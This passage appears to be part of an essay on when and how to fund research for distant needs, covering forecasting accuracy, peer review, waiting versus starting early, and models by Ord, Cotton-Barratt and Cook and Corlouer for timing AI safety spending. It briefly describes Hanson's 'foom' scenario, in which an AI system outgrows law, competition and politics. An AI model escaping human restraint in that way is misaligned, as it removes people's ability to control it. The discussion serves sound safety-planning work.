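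Still, the results are evidence that some people can see more than a few years ahead. Tetlock once wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. Tarsney thinks Tetlock may have been too pessimistic about his own earlier data, in which experts' accuracy fell towards chance over five years but stayed significantly above it. Tarsney knows of no comparable collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

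If a technology has a constant 10% chance of arriving in any five-year period, its chance of arriving within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The study also found that most forecasters who began with a five-year probability of 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than this formula implies. A funder can check for this common mistake by asking for both a short-range and a long-range probability, though the chance of arrival may not really be constant.

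More recent tournaments have asked about threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament from which Clancy took his figures for the dangers of biology. Specialists and skilled general forecasters spent four months discussing their estimates and had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and neither group materially changed the other's views. Nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet, including those that depend on when advanced AI arrives, so a funder can't check which group was right.

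### Knowing the situation but not the research

A funder can foresee a situation correctly and still pay for the wrong research. Kott and Perconti point out that a technology forecast may refer to a component, a complete system, or a capability that some unspecified system will provide. One forecast in their collection was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. A funder who believed this in the 1990s would still not have known whether batteries, cameras or radio links would limit the drones.

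Scoring a forecast as partly correct hides the same problem. Kott and Perconti imagine a forecast that a technology will perform two functions. By the target date it performs one, and the armed forces no longer want the other. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast partial credit, which seems fair, but a team that had spent ten years on the unwanted function would have produced nothing anyone needed.

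Even a famously successful forecast may give little guidance. Many people admire John Maynard Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) for foreseeing German resentment and another war. Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody in 1919 could have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the policy of appeasement, and that many critics of the peace treaty may later have been keen to appease Hitler. If so, people who were right about the danger later supported the wrong response to it.

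Shor's algorithm was unusually helpful because it showed cryptographers which mathematical problems to avoid. Most forecasts of distant needs are much less specific, which may be why nobody seems to have scored their accuracy. Muehlhauser writes that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants were imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a decision are almost impossible to state precisely, or would take far too much work.

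A conditional forecast is a partial remedy. The theory's supporters could predict that if the technology is on sale by 2060, its builders will have no way other than the theory to test a design before using it. An independent expert could judge that claim, which is more specific than a prediction that the theory will be "relevant". The political scientist Paul Poast, another of the commentators, notes that decision-makers often learn more from what would raise or lower a risk than from a single probability. For example, if the theory is needed only when engineers choose one of two designs, the funder can watch which design they are choosing.

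### How well reviewers choose projects

Most funders rely on expert reviewers to judge which projects are likely to succeed. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, compared reviewers' scores with the results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse (roughly the distance from an average grant to the edge of the worst sixth) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The pattern held after they controlled for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers were not simply rewarding well-known names.

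Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores poorly distinguished the more productive of these grants from the rest.

Both findings can be true, because reviewers may be able to tell strong applications from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. But an agency that can fund only one application in ten, as is sometimes the case at the NIH, needs reviewers to rank the strong ones. A funder with several good proposals for the same distant need might lose little by choosing among them by lottery.

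Neither study measures usefulness decades later. Citations and patents mostly reflect what other people could use fairly soon, and a project can do well on both without helping anyone in forty years. Both studies also cover only grants that the NIH funded, so they can't show whether reviewers rejected better proposals. The closest thing to a long-range test is the study of 101 promising medical discoveries. About twenty years later, only five had led to a licensed treatment.

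### When short-range forecasts are enough

Planners tend to want long-range forecasts whether or not they are accurate. The economist Kenneth Arrow was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. He recalled that colleagues found their month-ahead forecasts no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

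Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, asked how much long-range accuracy is worth to someone who can change course as new forecasts arrive. Millner and Heyen had already set out the model in a 2018 draft. In every period there is a best choice, θ, which the decision-maker doesn't know for certain. She inherits a choice X from the previous period and replaces it with X′. Her loss in that period is

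½(X′ − θ)² + ½α(X′ − X)²

The term with θ is the penalty for being badly adapted to current conditions. The term with α is the penalty for changing course, and a larger α increases the penalty for every change.

Sudden changes cost much more than gradual ones because the cost rises with the square of the distance moved. Moving ten units at once costs 50α, while ten moves of one unit cost 5α in total. An early warning could therefore cut the adjustment cost by nine-tenths, which looks like a strong argument for long-range forecasts.

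But she also receives a new forecast of every future period each time she makes a choice. If she is preparing for period 10, she first has a forecast from ten periods ahead, then one from nine, and so on. Millner and Heyen measure accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The precisions of successive forecasts add up, so an accurate forecast shortly before period 10 can make up for earlier poor ones.

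She does best by choosing a weighted average of her present position and the choices she expects to be best in each period from now on. Suppose α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and a loss next period counts 95% as much as a loss now. She then puts 58% of the weight on her present position, 19% on the current period, 11% on the next, and only about 0.05% on the one ten periods from now. If α is higher, she gives relatively more weight to distant periods, but she also moves less.

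Millner and Heyen also gave the decision-maker a fixed total of precision to divide among forecasts at all horizons. She put most of it one to four steps ahead and very little beyond ten, even when changing course was very expensive. Long-range forecasts can look more valuable when each is considered alone, because people know least about the distant future and so have most to learn. With the same α, and uncertainty that grows quickly with distance, a little extra precision ten steps ahead can seem worth more than twice as much as the same amount one step ahead. But that comparison leaves out the forecasts that will arrive in between.

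A step here is the time between one forecast and the next, which could be a day for weather or three months for inflation. One to four steps means one to four years for a funder who reviews an agenda every year, and five to twenty for one who reviews it every five years. A funder therefore can't use the model to decide how many years ahead to look. The model does suggest that regular reviews can replace some long-range foresight. The philosopher Toby Ord calls our poorer view of distant problems nearsightedness, and treats it as a reason to delay some research.

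The result depends on being able to adjust later. The American Economic Association's summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it if the weather turns bad two months later. The farmer needs a forecast that reaches to the harvest.

Research with a long lead time is similar. If a method takes twelve years to develop and forecasts of the need for it become reliable only five years ahead, the reliable forecast comes seven years too late. In the model, the decision-maker can always reach the right position quickly by paying enough, but money can't always speed up research, such as a forestry experiment that requires forty years of tree growth.

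Millner and Heyen mention two further limits of their model. Loss in the model depends only on how far the choice is from the best one, so being unprepared for a disaster counts as no worse than being equally badly prepared for a minor change. The model also assumes that the decision-maker can't affect the environment, so they think it suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's efforts to reduce emissions. An agenda meant to change how engineers build a technology is more like reducing emissions, because the research could alter the situation that the funder is trying to forecast.

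### Research that helps in many scenarios

Supporters of early research can reply that an agenda need not rest on one forecast if it would help in many possible futures. Suppose the funder's best guess about the technology's design has a 30% chance of being right. A narrow theory worth 100 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong has an expected value of 30. A broad theory would help with designs that together have a 90% chance, so it is the better choice if it would be worth more than about 33 with each of them. If better forecasts raised the chance of the best guess to 60%, the broad theory would have to be worth more than about 67.

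Research that applies to many possible situations is most attractive when forecasts are least reliable, but it can address each situation in less depth. MIRI's logical induction, for example, assumes very little about the system that might use it, but it is too slow for any real system to use.

A funder could also divide the money among several narrow projects. Suppose there are five equally likely designs, each needs a separate solution that takes 1,000 units of work, and each solution is worth 100 if engineers choose that design. The funder can pay for 1,000 units in total. The result depends on what an unfinished solution is worth:

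| Shape of return | Expected value of 1,000 units on one design | Expected value of 200 units on each of five |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold | 20 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 20 | 77 |

If returns are logarithmic, the first 200 units yield roughly 77% of the value, so the funder has most of a solution whichever design the engineers choose. The funder has only five unfinished projects if returns depend on reaching a threshold. NIST avoided this problem because outside teams submitted complete encryption systems, so it could lose Rainbow and SIKE and still have others to choose from.

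Broad research is also more likely to happen anyway, because more people have a use for it. Suppose the broad theory would be worth 50 with each design it covers, for an expected value of 45 against the narrow theory's 30. If the chance that nobody else would finish the theory in time is 20% for the broad one and 40% for the narrow one, the broad theory's counterfactual value is 9 and the narrow theory's is 12. The narrow theory is then the better choice, even though it is less likely to be useful.

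A claim that research will be useful in many scenarios is itself a forecast, and all the scenarios on a funder's list may share the same mistake. The Monterey guidelines could have applied to many kinds of self-copying machine, but most of the guidelines would be irrelevant to the stationary factories Drexler later favoured. A funder can test such a claim by asking the researchers to describe a plausible future in which their results would be useless. If they can't think of one, their claim may be as hard to check as the 1964 forecast of "wide access".

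## When is it better to wait, and which work should not wait?

A funder who can't foresee what a distant situation will require could keep the money and reconsider in ten years. The most explicit arguments for and against waiting come from the debate about advanced AI.

### The objection that it is too early

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist then at Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he accepted that people might one day live on Mars and die of its pollution, but said it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He said he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant, since he saw no path from the software he was building to software that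 turns evil.

Ng also thought that talk of killer robots was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs to automation (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies were already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thought this was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would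 breathe there.

The asteroid analogy is a good answer to Ng's point about distance, but a weaker one to his point about not knowing what to do, because engineers who know an asteroid's size and path also know roughly what they have to achieve. Russell's reply is that we can already see one flaw in how engineers build AI systems, which is that they give them a fixed objective to pursue. He wants them to build systems that remain unsure what people want. If he is right about the flaw, researchers can start working on it without knowing what future systems will look like.

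The two sides may disagree less about what to do than about how to describe it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the remark that ends Russell's chapter on the debate. According to the remark, sceptics and believers both think that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary work and that nobody should panic, but they state the two points in opposite order. The economist Robin Hanson, a leading sceptic, wrote in a comment on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* that a few people should work now on any problem that will eventually need attention, so that somebody can raise the alarm. He objected to calls for much more than that.

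### Saving money for later research

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson gives two reasons for waiting: people will know more later, and they will have more resources if they save them. In an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), he suggested that people tempted to spend money on studying AI control should consider saving the money until they understand more, or improving the general institutions that keep organisations under control, which would help with other problems too.

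If a funder invests 100 for thirty years at 3% above inflation, the fund grows to 243. If researchers' salaries rise by 1.5% a year above inflation, the money will then pay for about 55% more research than it would today. By Bostrom's argument about discovery, waiting for this gain doesn't delay any benefit if nobody can use the research before year 40.

Hanson supports his advice with history. He thinks people have learned to control machines and organisations mostly by seeing real ones misbehave, and less by working out the problem in the abstract. Thinking hard a thousand years ago about how to control a complex company would have done little good, and there was still time to work on the problem once such companies existed. Likewise, he argues, nobody in the year 1000 should have founded a research field to study nuclear war, because a field need only exist shortly before people use it.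 He also worries that if people raise the alarm about AI too early, the public will have learned to ignore them by the time the problem is acute.

The history of the four research agendas partly supports Hanson. He says useful advance work usually starts from a concrete design, and the cryptographers had one while the Monterey workshop did not. But the cryptographers would probably have been too late if they had waited until a quantum computer was built.

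His forecast is a bigger problem. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, which looks very long today. But his rule doesn't depend on that estimate. Under the rule, if the need is fifteen years off and a field takes fifteen years to build, the funder should start now.

Hanson allows an important exception in *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now* (2017). "Foom" is his name for a scenario in which one small team's AI system improves so fast that within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law, competition and politics could no longer restrain it, so the outcome would depend on how the team had designed it. Researchers would have to finish their work on AI risk before this happened, and since nobody could predict when it would happen, they would have to start early. Hanson accepts this reasoning but thinks the scenario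 is unlikely.

The exception depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, meaning whether progress comes in a few large jumps or many small steps. Suppose a technology is on average 200 years away. If it will arrive in a single jump that is equally likely in any year, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year and almost a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. If instead it needs 200 advances that take a year each on average, it will almost certainly arrive between 160 and 240 years from now. Hanson thinks most innovation resembles the second case, and cites the fairly smooth rise in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800.

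Small steps give useful warning only if people can tell how many remain. Hanson concedes that for someone with no idea how many remain, the date would again be more or less random. Even if the arrival is slow, the warning may be too short to develop a solution.

The more a piece of research could be worth relative to its cost, the less risk of being late a funder should accept. Suppose the research costs 10 and will be worth 60 if a need for it arises, which has a 50% chance. Paying for it now has an expected net value of 0.5 × 60 − 10, or 20. Waiting to learn whether the need will arise, and paying only if it will, has an expected net value of 0.5 × (60 − 10), or 25. Waiting is therefore better unless there is more than a 20% chance that the funder will learn of the need too late for the research to help. If the research would be worth 600 instead of 60, starting now is worth 290 and waiting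 is worth 295, so even a 2% chance of being too late makes it better to start now. Waiting saves an expected 5 in both cases, but being too late loses much more when the research is worth 600.

### Ord's five factors

That calculation assumes that research done now would be as good as research done later. Toby Ord thinks it often wouldn't be. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he examines how the value of work depends on when someone does it. He focuses on existential risks, such as human extinction, but most of his reasoning applies to any distant need. Of his five factors, nearsightedness favours later work, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour earlier work.

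To illustrate nearsightedness, he imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had studied the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI research would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have avoided the risk by working later.

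Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. This is a guess, but ordinary doubts are enough to produce a similar number. If a researcher has a 50% chance of choosing the right danger, a 50% chance of choosing the right approach and a 40% chance that nobody else would have done the work, her work has a tenth of the expected value it would have if she could settle all three questions first. Better tools would increase the advantage of waiting.

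A factor of ten reverses the answer in the example above. If the research would be worth 600 done later but only 60 done today, starting now has an expected net value of 20, compared with 29.5 for waiting, even with a 90% chance that waiting will be too late.

So much depends on whether the factor is ten, and it must vary widely between kinds of research. The Monterey guidelines may have been worth less than a tenth as much as later work. The cryptographers' early work was hardly worse than later work, because they knew which attack they had to resist.

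Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if it isn't. The earlier this happens, the more it is worth. If twenty researchers are working on the wrong problem, discovering this in year 2 instead of year 10 saves 160 years of their work. Ord's own example is a movement that trains specialists to deal with one danger when it should be developing more general skills.

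Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean anything that lastingly increases what a person or organisation can do, such as getting a degree, managing time better, gaining political influence or making an organisation less likely to collapse. Someone who gets a degree early in a career has more years to use it.

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Investment is the simplest kind, and Ord expects returns of a few per cent a year to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. This is more than the 55% above because he doesn't allow for rising salaries. Persuading other people to join a cause may work much better. He thinks an hour spent on this early on could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. If that hour at first brought in only one hour of somebody else's time, reaching a hundred in thirty years would take growth of almost 17% a year, which few movements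 could keep up for so long. Ord expects growth to level off once the most interested people have joined, and he warns that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

Serial depth is the number of steps that people must complete one after another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Ord is least certain about this factor, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. Post-quantum cryptography took decades, but nobody knows how much of that time a larger group could have saved.

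Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific dangers to later decades. Poor foresight matters less when building up money, influence and supporters, because people can later direct them to whatever turns out to matter. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

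Ord made exceptions for some early "object-level" research, or research on the danger itself. It may show whether the danger is credible and which part of it to focus on. It may also give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. It helps with fundraising too, because a movement that stays abstract for a long time will struggle to keep its supporters. In each case, he valued the early research for its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth.

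MIRI's theory looks better by this standard than by its use in actual systems, because it helped the institute win a larger grant and gave later researchers some of their concepts. Learning from human preferences fits Ord's advice less well, because it was specific research that came into wide use within eight years of his essay. Nearsightedness was less of a problem for this method because researchers could test it on existing systems.

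In 2026 a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, reshared the essay, which Ord had written for the Global Priorities Project. The curator asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly since the essay was written, or should have put more into increasing its funding, influence, general expertise and size. One reader answered, tentatively, that the movement still had less talent and power than it needs to tackle big problems, and that people had several times taken resources away from activities that were helping it grow. Another thought it might have been worth investing more in community growth. A third favoured an answer based on the view that AI is less likely to arrive early than the people who dominate the discussion believe.

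A few comments from members of a movement are weak evidence that the movement should have grown faster. Whether Ord was right also depends on when the research will be needed, which is still unknown. He left much of the specific research until after 2024, which allows plenty of time if it is needed in 2050 but very little if it is needed in 2030. Owen Cotton-Barratt's reply focuses on the early dates, when few people would have had time to prepare.

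### The wait calculation

Better tools are a further reason to wait, and if they improve at a known rate, the best starting date is easy to work out. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated it for a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves today may be overtaken by one that leaves later, but if everyone keeps waiting for a faster ship, nobody leaves. Kennedy showed that one departure date gives the earliest arrival. With growth of 1.4% a year, that date was about 635 years away and the journey would then take 145 years, according to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) gives 712 years for the wait and journey combined.

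Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers had already applied the idea to computers in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, researchers with a calculation that would take 41.2 months should wait a year and then buy a new computer, because they would finish about three months earlier than if they had started at once.

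For a slower example, suppose a research project needs 40 years with today's tools, and tools double in speed every 10 years. If researchers wait s years and then keep the tools they start with, they finish in year

s + 40 × 2^(−s/10)

Each extra year of waiting adds a year to the first term, the wait, and takes about 6.9% off the second, the work. Waiting therefore brings the finish forward only while the work would take longer than 1 ÷ 0.069, or about 14.4 years. The work shrinks to that length by year 14.7. Researchers who start at that point finish in year 29, eleven years before colleagues who started at once.

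The result depends on keeping the same tools throughout. Kennedy (2013) makes this assumption explicit for space travellers, whose technology stays the same once they leave. Most researchers can buy a new computer or learn a new method halfway through. If they start now and always use the best tools available, the amount of work they have done by year T, measured in years of work at today's speed, is

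(10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

This reaches 40 in year 19. Nobody who starts later can beat them, because a late starter has the same tools in every year and has done less work.

| Start | Finish if tools stay the same | Years of work | Finish with upgrades | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 40.0 | 40.0 | Year 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Year 10 | Year 30.0 | 20.0 | Year 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Year 15 | Year 29.1 | 14.1 | Year 24.9 | 9.9 |
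| Year 20 | Year 30.0 | 10.0 | Year 27.6 | 7.6 |
| Year 30 | Year 35.0 | 5.0 | Year 34.3 | 4.3 |

With upgrades, waiting saves labour but not time. Researchers who start in year 20 finish about eight years later than those who start now, but do less than half as much work.

If nobody can use the result before year 40, saving labour may matter more than finishing early. Researchers could start in year 37, work for less than three years and still finish in time, but with no margin for error. If their tools doubled in speed every 15 years instead of every 10, they would finish in year 43. Researchers who started now would finish in year 23 even at the slower rate.

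Rates of progress change. *Simulations* (2012), which includes the same calculation in its advice on when not to compute, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. The physicist René Heller revised Kennedy's work in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017). He drew a growth curve from a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about 1 metre per second, to the Voyager 1 spacecraft in 2015, at 17 kilometres per second. This is growth of about 4.7% a year, more than three times Kennedy's rate. But a reader of Centauri Dreams objected that Voyager dates from the 1970s and that spacecraft leaving Earth have not become appreciably faster since. Anyone who had relied on the curve in 1977 would have waited forty years for very little gain in speed. Kennedy thought it irrational to delay in the hope of a breakthrough, and noted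 that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change.

The upgrade column also slightly overstates the benefit of starting early, because it assumes that adopting new tools takes no time or money and that earlier work stays valid. If a better instrument means repeating every measurement, the project is closer to Kennedy's ship. Both columns also assume that tools improve whether or not anyone starts. In research, people often develop better methods by working on the problem, so those methods may never come if everyone waits for them. Tools from other fields are safer to wait for, and AI systems that can do research may be the most important of these.

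### Work that should not wait

Better tools can't shorten every kind of work. If the researchers spend 26 of the project's 40 years waiting for trees to grow, tools can speed up only the other 14. That is less than 14.4 years, so the researchers should start at once even if they can never upgrade. The same applies to long chains of steps that new tools don't speed up and extra people can't share.

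Research that may redirect other people's work should also come early. For example, a study of whether a danger is real should come before research on how to prevent it. Uncertainty about what will matter later is a poor reason to postpone such studies, because they help reduce that uncertainty.

Training is similar because its benefits accumulate. A funder who plans to spend a large sum in year 30 will need experienced researchers to fund, and saved money can't produce them at short notice. Some of those researchers will have to work on actual problems in the earlier years, even if the solutions are soon out of date.

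Waiting is dangerous when people can't correct a mistake after the situation arrives. Hanson's sudden takeoff is the extreme case. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he also mentions a milder one, in which features of a design become entrenched and make later improvements harder to introduce. He thinks people can often still change these features with enough effort. The slow replacement of the world's encryption shows how much effort that can take.

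Research that people can use before its final result arrives loses some of its value with every year of delay. In the earlier example of an agenda aimed at year 40, the gains before year 35 accounted for 151 of the total value of 259. A funder who waited until year 35 would lose all of those gains, whatever happened to the final result.

The funder's theory has few of these features. Most of the work on it could probably wait until engineers have chosen a design, provided they choose at least five years before the technology is ready, since the work might take that long. But the funder has no reason to put off a short study of whether any likely design would need the theory, because the study would cost little and could show that the whole agenda is unnecessary.

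## How should effort be divided when nobody knows when the results will be needed?

A funder who plans to start work five years before a technology is ready needs to estimate when that will be, but the possible dates may range from ten to seventy years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that early dates deserve more work than their probability alone suggests, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then.

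Ord advises leaving most specific research for later decades, but the argument limits how far that advice applies. Only people working today can do anything about a danger that comes early, while later researchers can still work on one that comes late.

### Why an early date raises the value of extra work

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units of work to solve, and its difficulty is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. Researchers will have done 100 units of work by year 15 and 1,000 by year 50. The logarithmic formula for problems of unknown difficulty then gives a 50% chance of a solution by year 15 and a 75% chance by year 50.

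One extra unit of work raises the chance by about 0.11 percentage points if the results are needed in year 15, but by only 0.011 if they are needed in year 50. Even if the late date is four times as likely, an extra unit aimed at the early date is worth two and a half times as much as one aimed at the late date.

Cotton-Barratt applied this reasoning to research on making advanced AI safe. He compared a case in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Researchers preparing for the earlier case might have to assume a particular kind of AI and solve only some of the problem, while those preparing for the later one have time to recruit people or attempt something more comprehensive.

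Three things determine the value of an extra unit of work on either case:

- p, the probability that the case arises
- n, how relevant work done now is, compared with work done just before the AI arrives
- r, the total resources people will have put into the problem by then, adjusted for relevance

With logarithmic returns, the extra unit raises the chance of success by n ÷ r times a constant, which depends on how uncertain the difficulty is. Multiplying by p gives the expected value. Cotton-Barratt expects the constants to be similar for S and L, so they cancel when one value is divided by the other:

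v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

The resource ratio is inverted, with L divided by S, because an extra unit of work is worth less when others do more. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that S was 0.22 times as likely as L, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to S as to L, and that L would receive 10 times as many resources as S. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on S was worth about three times as much as extra work on L.

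That figure applies only to the next unit of work, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the budget should go to S. Each additional unit of work on S is less valuable than the one before. If S would otherwise receive 100 units and L 1,000, an extra unit is worth the same in both cases once S has 330. With logarithmic returns, the total work for each date should be proportional to its probability times the relevance of current work. But the total for a late date includes all the work people will do in later decades, so today's funder may have to concentrate on the early date to reach the right proportions.

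Uncertainty about r makes late work more valuable than a simple average would suggest. If the late total is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, its average is 5,050. But an extra unit of late work does most of its good if the total turns out to be 100, so its expected value is the same as if the total were certain to be about 198. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends averaging 1 ÷ r rather than r.

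### When work attracts more work

The calculation above assumes that extra work today doesn't change how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a growth model in which it does. Total work grows exponentially in this model, and raising the total so far by 1% also raises every later total by 1%.

Suppose researchers have done 10 units on the problem in the earlier example, and someone adds one more:

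| | Total without the extra unit | If the unit adds only itself | If it raises all later work in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need in year 15 | 100 | 101 (chance rises 0.11 points) | 110 (rises 1.03 points) |
| Need in year 50 | 1,000 | 1,001 (rises 0.011 points) | 1,100 (rises 1.03 points) |

If the extra unit adds only itself, decades of other people's work make it a tiny part of the total. In the growth model it remains the same percentage of the total, so its effect on the chance of success doesn't depend on the date. What matters is how large a percentage it is to begin with. If h is the work people have already done on each case, then

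v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)]

The median estimate was that L had received three times as much work as S. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so extra work on S was worth about two-thirds as much as extra work on L.

Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose two extreme assumptions and expected the truth to lie between them. The assumption that work keeps growing exponentially until the need arrives favours L, and he thought it unrealistic. In the table, attracting others makes the extra unit about ten times as valuable for the early date and almost a hundred times as valuable for the late one. He therefore concluded that work on the late case is useful mainly for attracting more work, and that people should design it for that purpose.

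### How much the medians can bear

Very few people supplied the estimates. Eight of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated the ratio of probabilities after discussing it, and he had only five estimates of each of the other quantities, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of S to L | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of current work to S and L | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
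| Total resources for L to S | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work so far on L to S | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

If extra work doesn't lead to further work, extra work on S is worth 0.12 times as much as extra work on L using the lowest estimate of every ratio, and 153 times as much using the highest. In the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt accepted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer.

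He also warned that much depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra unit instead falls with the square root of total work, the tenfold difference in resources matters by a factor of only about 3.2. The result then drops from 3.3 to 1.04, making work on S and L almost equally valuable. If returns don't diminish at all, the difference in resources doesn't matter, and work on L is worth three times as much as work on S.

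Cotton-Barratt thought S and L were of similar value, meaning that neither was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one should usually beat an ordinary one in the other. He also leaned weakly towards more work on S, partly for a reason neither model includes. If an early arrival has a 1% chance, people who spend twenty years preparing for it will most likely look foolish afterwards, so few will volunteer. He recognised that people also like problems that feel close and concrete, which would draw them towards S, but guessed that this effect was weaker.

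### Being ready at every possible date

A funder can't work out how fast to spend by comparing two periods. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision for a single funder who controls all of one donor community's money for AI safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over the companies and governments that shape AI, and invests the rest.

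Research and influence are stocks that spending builds up and time wears away. With Cook's best guesses, the research stock R changes each year by

(spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03R

The exponent means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research. Spreading a sum evenly over ten years would therefore produce about five times as much research as spending it all in one year, before counting interest and decay. The last term means that existing research loses about 3% of its value a year as people forget it or AI changes. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in 2.8 years. Competition from other groups also raises its price, eventually to fifty times the 2015 level.

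Together, the stocks determine the funder's preparedness, A, and if AGI arrives now the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(A − A₀)))

The chance of success, Q, follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases. A₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and k sets how steep the curve is. An extra unit of preparedness adds about k × Q × (1 − Q) to the chance of success, which is 0.25k when Q is 50% but only 0.09k when Q is 10% or 90%. Further research on a nearly hopeless problem therefore becomes more valuable as the work progresses, then less valuable once Q passes 50%.

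The funder tries to maximise the average of Q over all the dates on which AGI might arrive, weighted by their probabilities. Cook and Corlouer also discount by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work useless. Averaging over dates gives unfinished research a value even if nobody can use it before the need arises. For example, suppose a funder can either spend steadily or save for twenty years and then spend heavily:

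| Need arises in | Chance of success, steady spending | Chance of success, saving first | Probability on an early forecast | Probability on a late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 25% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Year 20 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Year 30 | 45% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Year 40 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

On the early forecast, steady spending gives an average chance of 38.5% and saving gives 35%. On the late forecast, steady spending gives 44% and saving gives 52%. A funder who looked only at year 40 would save under either forecast and give no credit for the half-finished research of years 10 and 20. The method leaves out by-products and any use people make of the results before the need arises, so a funder would have to add those separately.

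### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer solved their equations for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. On average, the funder did best by spending these shares of capital each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is close and the slowest if it is far away. With decades to spare, the funder can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years is too short for that.

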